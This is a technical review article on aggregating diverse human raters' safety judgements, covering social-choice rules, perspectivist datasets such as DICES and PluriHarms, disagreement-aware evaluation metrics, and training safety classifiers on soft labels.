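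*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters raters by how often they agree, rather than by demographics. A model with one classifier per cluster performed better than both majority-label training and per-rater models, and took less computation to train than the per-rater models. Clusters could also include groups that no demographic category would identify, such as people who recognise a coded slur.

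### Average welfare and the worst-off group

Even with better predictions, someone must decide whose preferences should prevail. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a problem in social choice theory, which studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) contrasts two standard rules. The utilitarian rule maximises total welfare, and the egalitarian rule maximises the welfare of whoever is worst off.

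To apply them to a safety label, suppose a person gains 1 if the label matches their own judgement and 0 otherwise. A group's welfare is then the share of its members who agree with the label. Suppose group A is 80% of the population and group B is the other 20%, and that 30% of A's members and 90% of B's flag an item.

| Label | Group A | Group B | Population average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
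| Safe | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Unsafe | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The utilitarian rule chooses "safe", as a post-stratified majority vote would. The egalitarian rule chooses "unsafe". With these payoffs, the egalitarian rule has a simple form. Under the label "unsafe", the worst-off group is the one with the lowest flag share, f_min. Under "safe", it is the one with the highest, f_max, and its welfare is 1 − f_max. The rule therefore labels an item unsafe when

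$$f_{\min} + f_{\max} > 1$$

whatever the sizes of the groups. For the "lynching tree" conversation, where flag shares ranged from 44% of White raters to 71% of Black raters, the sum is 1.15 and the label is "unsafe". For the slur-related image, on which Black raters unanimously disagreed with everyone else, the sum is exactly 1 and the rule gives a tie. Breaking it requires a judgement about which group has more at stake, which nobody can read off yes-or-no votes.

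Giving more weight to a targeted group's labels does not always raise the share of posts labelled harmful. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, three from members of the targeted group and three from outsiders. The two panels gave different labels to 27.5% of posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, especially posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews, but tended to miss harm in posts about Asians. Suvarna and colleagues treat the targeted group's label as the gold label, which fits their question of whether a post would be toxic *to that group*. Part of the 27.5% must be noise, since two panels of three from the same group would also disagree on many disputed posts. But the overall difference in ratings between group members and outsiders was statistically significant.

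Severity scores also let a rater exaggerate. If five raters score an item 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, the average is 0.6, but the last rater can raise it to 1.0 by answering 4 instead. The median is 0 in both cases. An analysis from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares averages and medians in the same way. Groups may also use a scale differently without trying to sway the result, so *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (2025) proposes calibrating ratings before combining them.

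In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* (2024), Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant examined how aggregation methods perform on safety data from demographically diverse raters. They found that safety labels contradict one another and that existing methods of reconciling them leave contradictions unresolved. The methods also erased differences between intersectional groups, which combine characteristics such as race and gender. Yang and colleagues suggest using measures of social welfare to show how much worse off a minority is under each method.

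Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe one way majority voting can produce contradictory labels. Two texts containing the same phrase can go to different panels, and one majority finds it offensive while the other does not. Weighting both panels to match the same population would reduce such contradictions. It could not satisfy people who want opposite labels, so measuring who loses under each rule is more useful than searching for a rule under which nobody loses.

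### Weak predictors and small groups

Critics of demographic weighting can point out that demographics are a weak predictor of how a particular person will vote. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) analyses sentiment ratings in which White raters' average agreement with the combined labels was 0.42 and Black raters' was 0.37. Agreement varied far more between individuals in each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26) and did not differ significantly by gender or politics.

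But a characteristic can change a label even when it predicts individual ratings poorly. With equal numbers of Black and White raters, guessing that every rater called the "lynching tree" conversation "unsafe" would be right 57.5% of the time. Knowing each rater's race would raise that only to 63.5%. Yet, as shown earlier, the difference between the groups is enough to change the usual majority label.

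Broad categories may also hide more cohesive groups. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports safety ratings of AI-generated images and divides the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than they agree with outsiders. The ratio was 1.03 for Generation Z raters as a whole but 1.38 for Black Generation Z raters.

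However, narrower groups need more raters. *Annotation alignment* (2024) used DICES ratings from 112 people in ten race-and-gender groups, about eleven per group. If half of a group would flag a conversation, an estimate from eleven people has a standard error of 15 percentage points. The dataset was too small to show whether GPT-4 matched some groups' ratings better than others'. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a hate-speech dataset with three raters per post, where a lone dissenter may represent a group or may have misread the post.

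Protective rules can amplify this noise. Suppose an evaluator labels an item unsafe whenever a majority of any group flags it, and there are ten groups with three raters each. If every rater has a 30% chance of flagging the item, the evaluator will label it unsafe 91% of the time, even though the groups do not differ.

The best remedy is to recruit more people from small groups. A *multilevel model*, which *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) recommends, can also help by estimating each group's view partly from the ratings of related groups. This has the same benefits and risks as shrinking raters' error tables towards an average.

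### Choosing the population

Even with perfect estimates, someone must choose the target population. Suppose Black, Latine and Asian people are equally numerous in the "lynching tree" example. The post-stratified majority label is then unsafe if White people make up less than about 74% of the population, and safe otherwise. A developer could defend choosing the chatbot's current users, a country's adults or the people the reply mocks, and these choices could give opposite labels.

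Gordon and colleagues admit that a user who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They reply that ordinary classifiers also have an implicit jury, which in their dataset was 74% White. They want organisations to publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try different ones. Bachmann and colleagues propose setting the weights through a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advice, though someone would still have to appoint the council. Evaluators who can't decide which weights to use could report harm rates for several populations, which would at least show whether the choice affects the results.

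A group's average also hides disagreement within the group. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) warns against assuming that everyone in a group shares its predicted opinion, and recommends using predictions to decide where to collect more ratings. Jury learning partly avoids this problem by modelling individuals and showing where each juror stands within their group. The final verdict can still hide the disagreement. If 71% of a group would flag an item, a random jury of twelve from that group has a majority for "unsafe" about 90% of the time, and the median verdict of 100 such juries would almost always be "unsafe". The user would see that 29% disagree only by looking at the individual predictions.

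Looking at the groups raters represent requires a dataset with individual votes and some information about the raters, which creates a privacy risk. A rater with a rare combination of characteristics may be identifiable, and their labels on hateful or sexual content can expose beliefs they would rather keep private.

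## Datasets that publish every rater's judgement

Anyone who wants to change a threshold, reweight raters or estimate their error rates needs the individual votes, though the votes alone are not enough to do all three. A *perspectivist dataset* publishes each rater's judgement, whereas an ordinary dataset gives only each item's final label.

| Published information | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
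| Each rater's label for each item | Apply another threshold, tie rule or soft label |
| A persistent identifier for each rater | Estimate strictness and error rates, or remove a rater |
| Rater attributes, such as age or country | Compare groups and reweight the panel |
| The guidelines and questions | Judge whether a dissenting vote is a mistake or an opinion |

A record of excluded raters is also useful. The public DICES files still contain the votes of raters whom Aroyo and colleagues excluded for poor work, so anyone who disagrees with an exclusion can restore that rater's votes.

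Readers can also use published votes to check reported figures. For the "lynching tree" conversation, Wang and colleagues report that 44% of White raters answered "unsafe", while *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* reports 36%. Anyone can count the votes to find out which is right. A majority of three White raters would call the conversation unsafe 41% of the time at the first figure and 30% at the second.

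### DICES

Aroyo and colleagues began with about 8,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe replies. They selected two sets.

| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Raters | 123, from the US | 173, from the US and India |
| Raters removed for low quality | 19 | 13 |
| Ratings per conversation | 123 (104 after removals) | 60 to 70 |
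| Conversations per rater | All | Some |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |
| Expert safety labels | Yes | No |

Every DICES-350 rater judged every conversation, so differences between groups can't be due to one group seeing worse conversations. This complete coverage has also made DICES useful for comparing language models with human raters and for simulating smaller panels.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, looked for shared views within groups of DICES-350 raters. They divided agreement within each group by agreement with outsiders, the ratio introduced in the previous section. To check whether a ratio could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and counted how often the random groups gave a more extreme value.

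Neither age nor gender mattered on its own. Among racial groups, only Latine raters had a ratio significantly above 1 (1.14). Larger differences appeared when race and gender were combined.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
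| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men agreed with each other often, largely because they called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe. White women agreed more with raters outside their group than with each other, so treating White raters as one group would hide both patterns.

The highest and lowest ratios are each based on nine people, and only the ratio for White men remained significant after a correction for the number of groups tested. Agreement is low in every row, and even among Latine women it is 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so two members of the same group disagree almost as often as two people from different groups.

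Which group agrees most internally also depends on the measure. Latine raters agree most by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, but White raters agree most by the average share of raters who choose their group's most popular answer. This is probably because White raters gave more "safe" answers, which raises both raw agreement and the agreement expected by chance.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* pooled both parts of DICES and fitted a multilevel model to the ratings of 252 people. Race and gender again mattered most in combination, especially for South Asian and East Asian women. More severe conversations worried raters of every race, but South Asian and Indigenous raters reacted most strongly. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so the result for that group needs a larger sample.

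### PluriHarms

Demographics are a crude substitute for values, which researchers can also try to measure directly. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the US to rate 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (maximally harmful). The raters imagined that an AI system answered each prompt helpfully and accurately, then used their own values to judge how much harm the answer could do. They also completed questionnaires about their moral views, life values, empathy and familiarity with AI.

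To get borderline prompts, Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 5,692 seed prompts in 11 versions, from benign to plainly harmful. An algorithm then chose 150 prompts, mostly from the middle of the range. One is a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents.

Li and colleagues used regression models to see what predicted the 15,000 ratings. Fixed effects, which represent measured features, explained 27.3% of the variance using features of the prompts and 2.3% using traits of the raters, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between those traits. People who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher ratings, while men and people who were more educated or more liberal gave lower ones.

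Values may account for more than 2.3% of the variance in harm judgements. Every rater saw the same prompts, which ranged from harmless to criminal, so much of the variance had to come from the prompts. Traits on their own can explain only why some people give higher ratings on average. Suppose half the raters score every fraud prompt 80 and every sexual prompt 20, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone's average across the two types is 50, so a trait that perfectly separated the two halves would explain none of the variance by itself, but its interaction with the type of prompt would explain all of it.

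Li and colleagues found such interactions, but they were small. The largest, between sexual content and a contrast of authority with universalism, changed ratings by 0.036 standard deviations. The researchers may also have missed relevant values, because they compressed 21 psychological scores into three factors that they call weakly interpretable.

Differences in values account for only part of the unexplained variance. Li and colleagues explained 39.1% of the variance by describing the prompts with a language model's internal activations, so the original features had missed some of the prompts' content. The rest comes partly from real differences of opinion, different habits in using the slider, and day-to-day changes in the same person's ratings.

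Li and colleagues then tested how well models could predict each person's ratings of 50 prompts when given the other 100 as examples. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| WildGuard, yes-or-no answer | 0.403 |
| Random guess | 0.386 |
| WildGuard, probability | 0.364 |
| SafetyAnalyst, fitted to average ratings | 0.361 |
| SafetyAnalyst, fitted to each rater | 0.311 |
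| GPT-4.1, no examples | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1, examples of average ratings | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1, examples from the same rater | 0.196 |

WildGuard and SafetyAnalyst are specialised safety models. WildGuard did worse than random guesses, partly because its yes-or-no answers can't match intermediate ratings. On a prompt rated 0.5, either answer is off by 0.5, while a uniformly random guess is off by 0.25 on average. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well WildGuard filters plainly harmful prompts.

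Giving GPT-4.1 examples of a rater's own ratings instead of average ratings cut its error by 23%. GPT-5 did about as well, with an error of 0.195. Some of this improvement may come from learning, for example, that a person rarely gives ratings above 60, which helps predict their ratings but is weak evidence of their values. GPT-4.1 did worse (0.233) when given a written summary of the rater's apparent values instead of the ratings.

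### Images and cultures

DIVE is the dataset of AI-generated images that includes the red paint picture. Its 637 raters come from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and each of its 1,000 pairs of prompt and image has between 20 and about 30 ratings. *Whose View of Safety?* reports a 0.57 probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a White rater for harm to themselves, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for Generation Z compared with Generation X. The generational difference was statistically significant but too small to matter much.

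Small average differences can still change labels. A simulation compared five-person panels drawn from one group with panels drawn from everyone else. Of the 450 images chosen for bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels would each probably flag 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the comparison panels would pass.

DIVE also has labels from raters trained in safety policy, who missed many images that the diverse raters considered biased. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of policy training from that of personal background, because that requires demographic information about the policy raters too, and they had none.

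*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 21 countries in eight regions. In the study, 4,309 people rated the offensiveness of 4,554 English social media comments, with at least three raters per region for each comment. Half the raters received a definition of extremely offensive language and half relied on their own, so the dataset can help researchers measure how much a definition changes people's answers. Raters also completed a questionnaire about moral values.

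The ratio of agreement within a region to agreement with other regions ranged from 1.00 in the Sinosphere (countries shaped by Chinese culture) to 1.36 in sub-Saharan Africa. Grouping people by moral values gave a wider range, from 0.75 to 1.46. But only one of the six value groups had a ratio above 1.05, compared with six of the eight regions, so people from the same region generally shared more distinctive views than people with similar moral values.

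Davani and colleagues also list comments that most raters called offensive in four regions but not in the other four, including one about transgender athletes. These examples are weak evidence of cultural difference when each region has only three votes. If half the people in every region found a comment offensive, the eight majorities would split four to four 27% of the time by chance.

Raters could also say that they didn't understand a comment. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. Since the comments were in English, the gap may partly reflect how willing people are to admit confusion. Davani and colleagues dropped these answers from their other analyses, which removed more votes from some regions than others.

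DIVE, D3CODE and PluriHarms all favour disputed items, so none of them shows how often people disagree about ordinary content.

### Scoring a model against every judgement

A model that predicts labels can match every majority and still misjudge how divided people are. To detect this, researchers compare the model's predicted probabilities q with the raters' vote shares p. One common score is cross-entropy:

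$$H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

where k runs over the labels. Lower is better, but the lowest possible score isn't zero when raters disagree, and one vote for a label that the model considered impossible makes the score infinite. The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids both problems by comparing p and q with their midpoint m:

$$d(p,q) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2 \frac{q_k}{m_k}}, \qquad m_k = \frac{p_k+q_k}{2}$$

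It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common. The simpler Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between p and q over all labels.

In this example, two models predict the share of raters who will flag each of three outputs.

| | Raters | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Output 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
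| Output 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Majority labels matched | | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Average flag share | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Cross-entropy (best possible 0.44) | | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan distance | | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The models have the same majority accuracy, but Model B predicts that the disputed second output is almost certainly safe. An evaluator who used Model B's predictions to estimate the average flag share would get 35% instead of 47%.

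These scores don't depend on who cast each vote. If one rater flags an output and another passes it, a model that predicts the reverse for each rater gets the vote share exactly right but both votes wrong. Error per rater measures these mistakes. For yes-or-no labels, it is the share of individual votes that the model gets wrong, averaged over items.

### The 2025 shared task

The Learning With Disagreements shared task is a public competition to predict raters' judgements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions of vote shares, individual votes or both. The 2023 edition covered hate speech and misogyny, but the four datasets in 2025 were about irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. The 2025 results are therefore only indirect evidence about safety labels.

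The organisers replaced cross-entropy with the Manhattan distance for categories. They used the Wasserstein distance for rating scales. It measures how far probability must move along the scale, so when a rater chose 4, it penalises a prediction of 3 less than a prediction of 1.

On the irony dataset, which had 506 raters and about five votes per item, the best team mispredicted 28.9% of individual votes. Always predicting the most frequent label was wrong for 31.6%, so information about the raters helped only slightly. The best Manhattan distance was 0.422, compared with 0.518 for predicting the same typical distribution every time.

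A distance of 0.422 is better than it looks, because the vote shares of five raters are noisy. If exactly half of all people would call a post ironic, a model that predicted this share would still have an average distance of 0.375 from the vote shares of random panels of five. Small panels therefore make a model look worse than it is, and scores from datasets with different panel sizes are hard to compare.

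Teams did much better on the two datasets in which the same four people labelled the items and explained their answers. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, the lowest error per rater was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% from predicting the most frequent label. The leading systems used the written explanations, which few safety datasets contain.

The top three teams overall predicted each rater's vote first and then combined the predictions into vote shares. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*) came second by showing a language model examples of each rater's earlier labels. The winning team also found that earlier labels helped greatly, while demographics had almost no effect. Another team, using a smaller model, got better predictions by including raters' nationality and ethnicity. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition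 did not test whether these methods work for new raters.

### Cost, privacy and sincere dissent

Large panels are expensive. PluriHarms paid 108 people $15 an hour for a task that took a median of 65 minutes, or roughly $1,750 in total and $12 per prompt. DIVE paid each rater $22.50, so its 637 raters cost at least $14,300, or $14 per image.

On a fixed budget, using more raters per item means labelling fewer items. The 36,400 ratings that remain in DICES-350 could have covered 7,280 conversations with five raters each. Only about 25 of its conversations, or 7%, concern misinformation. More raters would show more precisely what people think of those 25, but not how they would judge other kinds of misinformation.

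Detailed rater profiles also increase the privacy risk. D3CODE has only one rater from the Indian cultural sphere whose recorded gender is neither man nor woman. Anyone who knew that this person had taken part could look up all their answers, including those to the moral questionnaire. Davani and colleagues recognised that asking about non-binary gender is unsafe in many countries, and they did not ask about sexual orientation. In PluriHarms, most of the 100 raters probably have a unique combination of the ten demographic characteristics.

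Removing names offers limited protection, especially when a persistent identifier links hundreds of answers about race, sex and politics. The DICES consent form allowed Google to publish de-identified answers and let raters request deletion of their personal data, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Publishers could release the votes openly and give researchers access to raters' demographic attributes only on request. Broader demographic categories would also help, though they would hide differences such as the one between White men and White women in DICES.

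The hardest problem is deciding which unusual votes to trust. DICES treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one reason to check a rater's answers for carelessness. DIVE used a similar check for raters who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times. Either pattern may come from carelessness or from sincere but unusual views.

Attention checks depend less on a rater's opinions. For PluriHarms, Li and colleagues told raters at three random points to choose a number within a given range, and excluded the eight people who failed. The remaining raters rated three plainly harmful prompts 92 on average and three plainly harmless ones 7, so inattention probably doesn't explain most of their disagreement about borderline prompts.

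Even an attentive rater can be undecided and might answer differently a second time. Each PluriHarms rater scored each prompt once, and each DICES-350 rater rated each conversation once, so we can't tell from the votes who would give the same answer again. Having each rater repeat a random tenth of the items would add about 10% more ratings and give a direct estimate of how much disagreement is stable.

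## Training safety classifiers on soft labels

Published votes can also be used to train safety classifiers, which developers use to filter a chatbot's output. A safety classifier reads a text and outputs the probability that it is unsafe. Most are trained on one hard label per item. A classifier trained on vote shares learns to predict the fraction of raters who would flag the item.

### The loss and its gradient

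Let p be an item's vote share and q the classifier's output. With two labels, the cross-entropy from the previous section becomes the training loss

$$L = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

Training repeatedly adjusts the classifier to reduce this loss. The classifier computes q from a score z, with q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the gradient of the loss with respect to that score is

$$\frac{dL}{dz} = q - p$$

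Training on an item therefore lowers q when it is above p, raises it when it is below p, and leaves it unchanged when the two are equal. For an item with three flags and two passes, they are equal at q = 0.6. With the hard label "unsafe", the gradient is q − 1, which never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing q towards 1.

Training on each vote separately gives the same gradient if every item has the same total weight. Suppose k of an item's n raters flag it and each vote has weight 1/n. The votes together contribute

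$$\frac{k}{n}(q-1) + \frac{n-k}{n}\,q = q - \frac{k}{n}$$

which is q minus the vote share. Without the 1/n weights, an item with ten raters would count twice as much as an item with five.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, show that a third method, drawing one of each item's votes at random on each pass through the data, has the same gradient on average. The random draws add noise, which is greatest when raters are evenly split.

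*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 training methods on six datasets. The two simplest alternatives to majority labels, soft labels and separate votes, did best in most cases, which the equivalences above help explain. Training on soft labels takes less compute, because separate votes multiply the number of training examples.

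### What a hard-label classifier predicts

A classifier that has memorised its training data will output nearly 100% for an item whose panel voted three to two for "unsafe". One that generalises well will give a less extreme output, because similar items have different majority labels. It learns the probability that a panel's *majority* would flag the item, which depends on the size of the panels that labelled the training data. The table shows what an ideal classifier would output in each case.

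| Raters who would flag the item | Trained on votes | Trained on majorities of 3 | Majorities of 5 | Majorities of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 2% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 100% |

A classifier trained on majority labels becomes more overconfident about how individual raters would label an item as the panel grows. In the theoretical model of Cheng and colleagues, the classifier's log-odds are too large by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of raters.

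A soft-label classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match how raters vote. For example, raters should cast 60% of their votes for "unsafe" on the items it scores at 60%. An operator can then choose a cutoff after training. A homework helper for children might block anything that more than 10% of raters would flag, while a general chatbot might use a cutoff of 50% and a tool for professional moderators 80%. All three could run the same classifier, and their operators could change the cutoffs without retraining it.

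Training on soft labels moves part of the value judgment from the people who label the data to the people who deploy the classifier and choose its cutoff, but the developer still decides who is on the annotator panel. Setting the cutoff by weighing missed harms against false alarms still requires the probability that an item is harmful, rather than the share of raters who labeled it harmful.

An operator could also lower the cutoff of a hard-label classifier. To block items that at least 20% of raters would flag, a classifier trained on majority votes of five raters would need a cutoff of 5.8%. But small errors matter more at such low outputs, and with majority votes of 101 raters, the classifier's outputs would be almost the same for an item that 10% of raters would flag and one that 20% would.

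### Ways to form the soft label

The simplest soft label is the vote share. Some researchers instead apply the softmax function to the counts. If label y received c_y votes, its probability is

$$\frac{e^{c_y}}{\sum_{l} e^{c_l}}$$

A 2–1 split becomes 73% to 27%, because e²/(e² + e) ≈ 0.73. Wright and Augenstein note that this gives every label some probability, even one that nobody chose. A third option is to use the posterior from a reliability model such as Dawid–Skene. The last column below shows this posterior, assuming equal priors and raters who are each 90% accurate on both labels.

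| Flags–passes | Vote share | Softmax of counts | Reliability posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 3–0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| 6–4 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 60–40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With two labels, the softmax depends only on the difference between the counts, so it treats 2–1 and 51–50 alike. It equals the reliability posterior for raters who are each 73% accurate, because each vote multiplies the odds by 0.731/0.269 ≈ e. Like Dawid–Skene, it assumes one true label per item, so it becomes a worse estimate of how many people would object as the panel grows.

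Soft labels can also include a rater's own doubt. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, let raters answer "unsure" about each possible category of an image, and in one version gave those answers half the weight of a "yes". A safety project could count "unsure" as half a flag.

### Calibration and accuracy in experiments

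The clearest evidence on calibration comes from images. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained networks to sort photographs into ten categories, using a dataset with about 50 votes per image. The average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy was 7.0 percentage points with majority labels and 1.9 with soft labels. Accuracy rose only from 85.7% to 86.9%.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on three datasets using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value. A divergence of zero means a perfect match with the vote shares.

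| Task | Raters per item | Accuracy, hard → soft | Divergence, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 |
| Disputed photographs | 50 | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 |

All three reductions in divergence are statistically significant, but only the first difference in accuracy is. The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but that is the figure for photographs alone, and the average of the three is about 20%. The soft-label models were also more uncertain on items that divided raters, though the correlation between model uncertainty and rater disagreement was still only 0.28 on the first task, up from 0.13.

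None of those tasks is about safety, but *Perspectives in Play*, by Muscato and colleagues, covers hate speech and abusive messages to chatbots, along with irony and stance (whether a news article supports a claim). Soft-label models predicted vote shares closer to the annotators' than majority-label models did in all eight comparisons, and had a higher F1, averaged over categories, in seven.

Soft labels raised F1 the most on the hate-speech posts from Gab, from about 48 to about 72, but the baseline was weak. The majority-label models, like the separate models discussed earlier, did little or no better than a classifier that never flags anything. The majority-label model that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained on the same posts would score about 76 on this measure, although the test sets differ. One of the two majority-label models for abusive messages also never flagged anything.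 In the five comparisons without this problem, soft labels raised F1 in four, on irony and stance, and lowered it by 12 points in the fifth, on abusive messages.

The stance results also rest on little data. In *Embracing Diversity*, a smaller study, Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025) reported that soft labels raised accuracy from 56.1% to 60.4% for the better of two models, a difference of six articles in a test set of 139. Average confidence fell from 57% to 49% for that model but rose from 40% to 46% for the other, so soft labels don't always make a model less confident. Both studies excluded items without a majority label, some of the items where soft labels should matter most.

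### Uncertainty on unfamiliar data

A classifier that is calibrated on its training data may not stay calibrated on new data. Wright and Augenstein examined this on four language tasks by training on one source and testing on another. Adding soft labels improved the models' uncertainty estimates on three of the four. The gains were largest on the two tasks with fewer than 1,000 training items.

No single method of forming soft labels was best on every task. The softmax worked well on the two small tasks but much worse on toxicity, the opposite of the reliability models' results described earlier. Agreement with gold labels did not reliably predict which method would produce the better classifier. On toxicity, vote shares matched the gold labels 78.4% of the time and Dawid–Skene 73.3%, but Dawid–Skene produced the better classifier. Wright and Augenstein recommend combining several soft labels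 into one distribution that is as close as possible to all of them. This method was best or nearly best on every task, so it is a reasonable choice for a developer who has no trustworthy data for comparing the options.

### Disputed posts in HateXplain

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* tests soft labels on HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts. Three raters labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The paper compares a model trained on majority labels, one trained on vote shares, and one that predicts the labels of 106 raters separately and averages the predictions.

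| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive disputes | 71% | 65% | 50% |

The study concludes that changes in training can't recover what majority voting discards, and that the fix has to be in how people label the data. But its accuracy figures are a poor test of soft labels. The study doesn't explicitly state which label counts as correct, but it assigns every disputed post to a single category, and the category counts fit the majority label. A model trained on majority labels therefore has an advantage, since it is tested on the same kind of label. A soft-label model that learned a 2–1 split perfectly would also give the majority label as its top answer, so accuracy wouldn't show that it had learned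 the split.

Scoring each prediction against a randomly chosen rater partly corrects for this. On disputed posts, the majority-label model matched the lone dissenter 29.1% of the time and the soft-label model 30.8%. Two of the three raters hold the majority view, so the models would match a random rater about 48.3% and 48.7% of the time, a negligible advantage for soft labels. A fuller test would compare the predicted probabilities with the vote shares, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

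Even the drop from 80% to 58% is partly due to small panels. Suppose a share p of all raters would call a post offensive and the rest would call it hateful. A panel of three splits in favour of "offensive" with probability 3p²(1 − p) and in favour of "hateful" with probability 3p(1 − p)². Among split panels, "offensive" therefore wins with probability p. If two thirds of raters would call each disputed post offensive, a classifier that always predicted the more popular label would score only 67% on these posts.

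The confidence figures are more informative. The majority-label model was on average 71% confident in its wrong predictions on posts that raters had called hateful or offensive. Training on soft labels reduced this modestly. The model with separate outputs was much less confident, as expected from averaging 106 predictions, but also less accurate.

The study also offers some evidence that these disputes are not just carelessness. Raters highlighted the words that justified their labels, and the highlights of pairs who chose different labels overlapped about as much as those of pairs who agreed (0.59 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1). The raters seem to have noticed the same words but applied different thresholds, though a rater who misunderstood the definitions could also have highlighted those words.

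Many safety filters wouldn't need to distinguish hateful posts from offensive ones. Raters disagreed only about that distinction on 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, so a filter that blocks both kinds can treat those 405 as unanimously unsafe.

### Better labels or softer labels

Collecting several votes per item can improve a classifier by correcting wrong labels, so comparing old hard labels with new soft ones mixes the effect of corrected labels with the effect of soft labels. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two by collecting about six new ratings per image of handwritten digits, then training on either the majority label or the soft label from the same votes. The new votes changed the label of about 3% of images. On disputed images, one network scored 69.8% with the new majority labels and 73.7% with soft labels, measured against the original labels. They conclude that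 soft labels improve accuracy, but that their greater benefit is better calibration on difficult images.

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of relabelling safety data in *Paved with True Intents*. They selected 1,275 prompts that were hard for an ensemble of classifiers to label, and had six students judge whether each was harmful. The students' labels differed from the original dataset's on 27.5% of prompts. Training on the students' labels instead of the originals, with the same prompts and training method, raised the classifier's mean F1 from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding the students' descriptions of what each user wanted raised it to 0.822.

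The first gain is small. Ferrao and colleagues' uncertainty intervals for two other models extend about 0.012 on either side, so chance could account for some of it. The test also provides little evidence about soft labels or aggregation. The students rated prompts on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful", but the researchers reduced these ratings to two categories before training. The researchers describe the new labels as aggregated human annotations, yet 1,050 of the 1,275 prompts had only one rating. The test does support the view that carefully relabelling difficult prompts can help, even when most of them have only one rater.

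### When soft labels fail

Small panels give crude soft labels. Three raters can produce only four vote shares, and if 80% of people would flag an item, all three raters will flag it 51% of the time, giving it a soft label of 1.0. If the classifier generalises, these errors average out across similar items, because the expected vote share equals the population's for any panel size. The errors do harm when the classifier memorises individual items.

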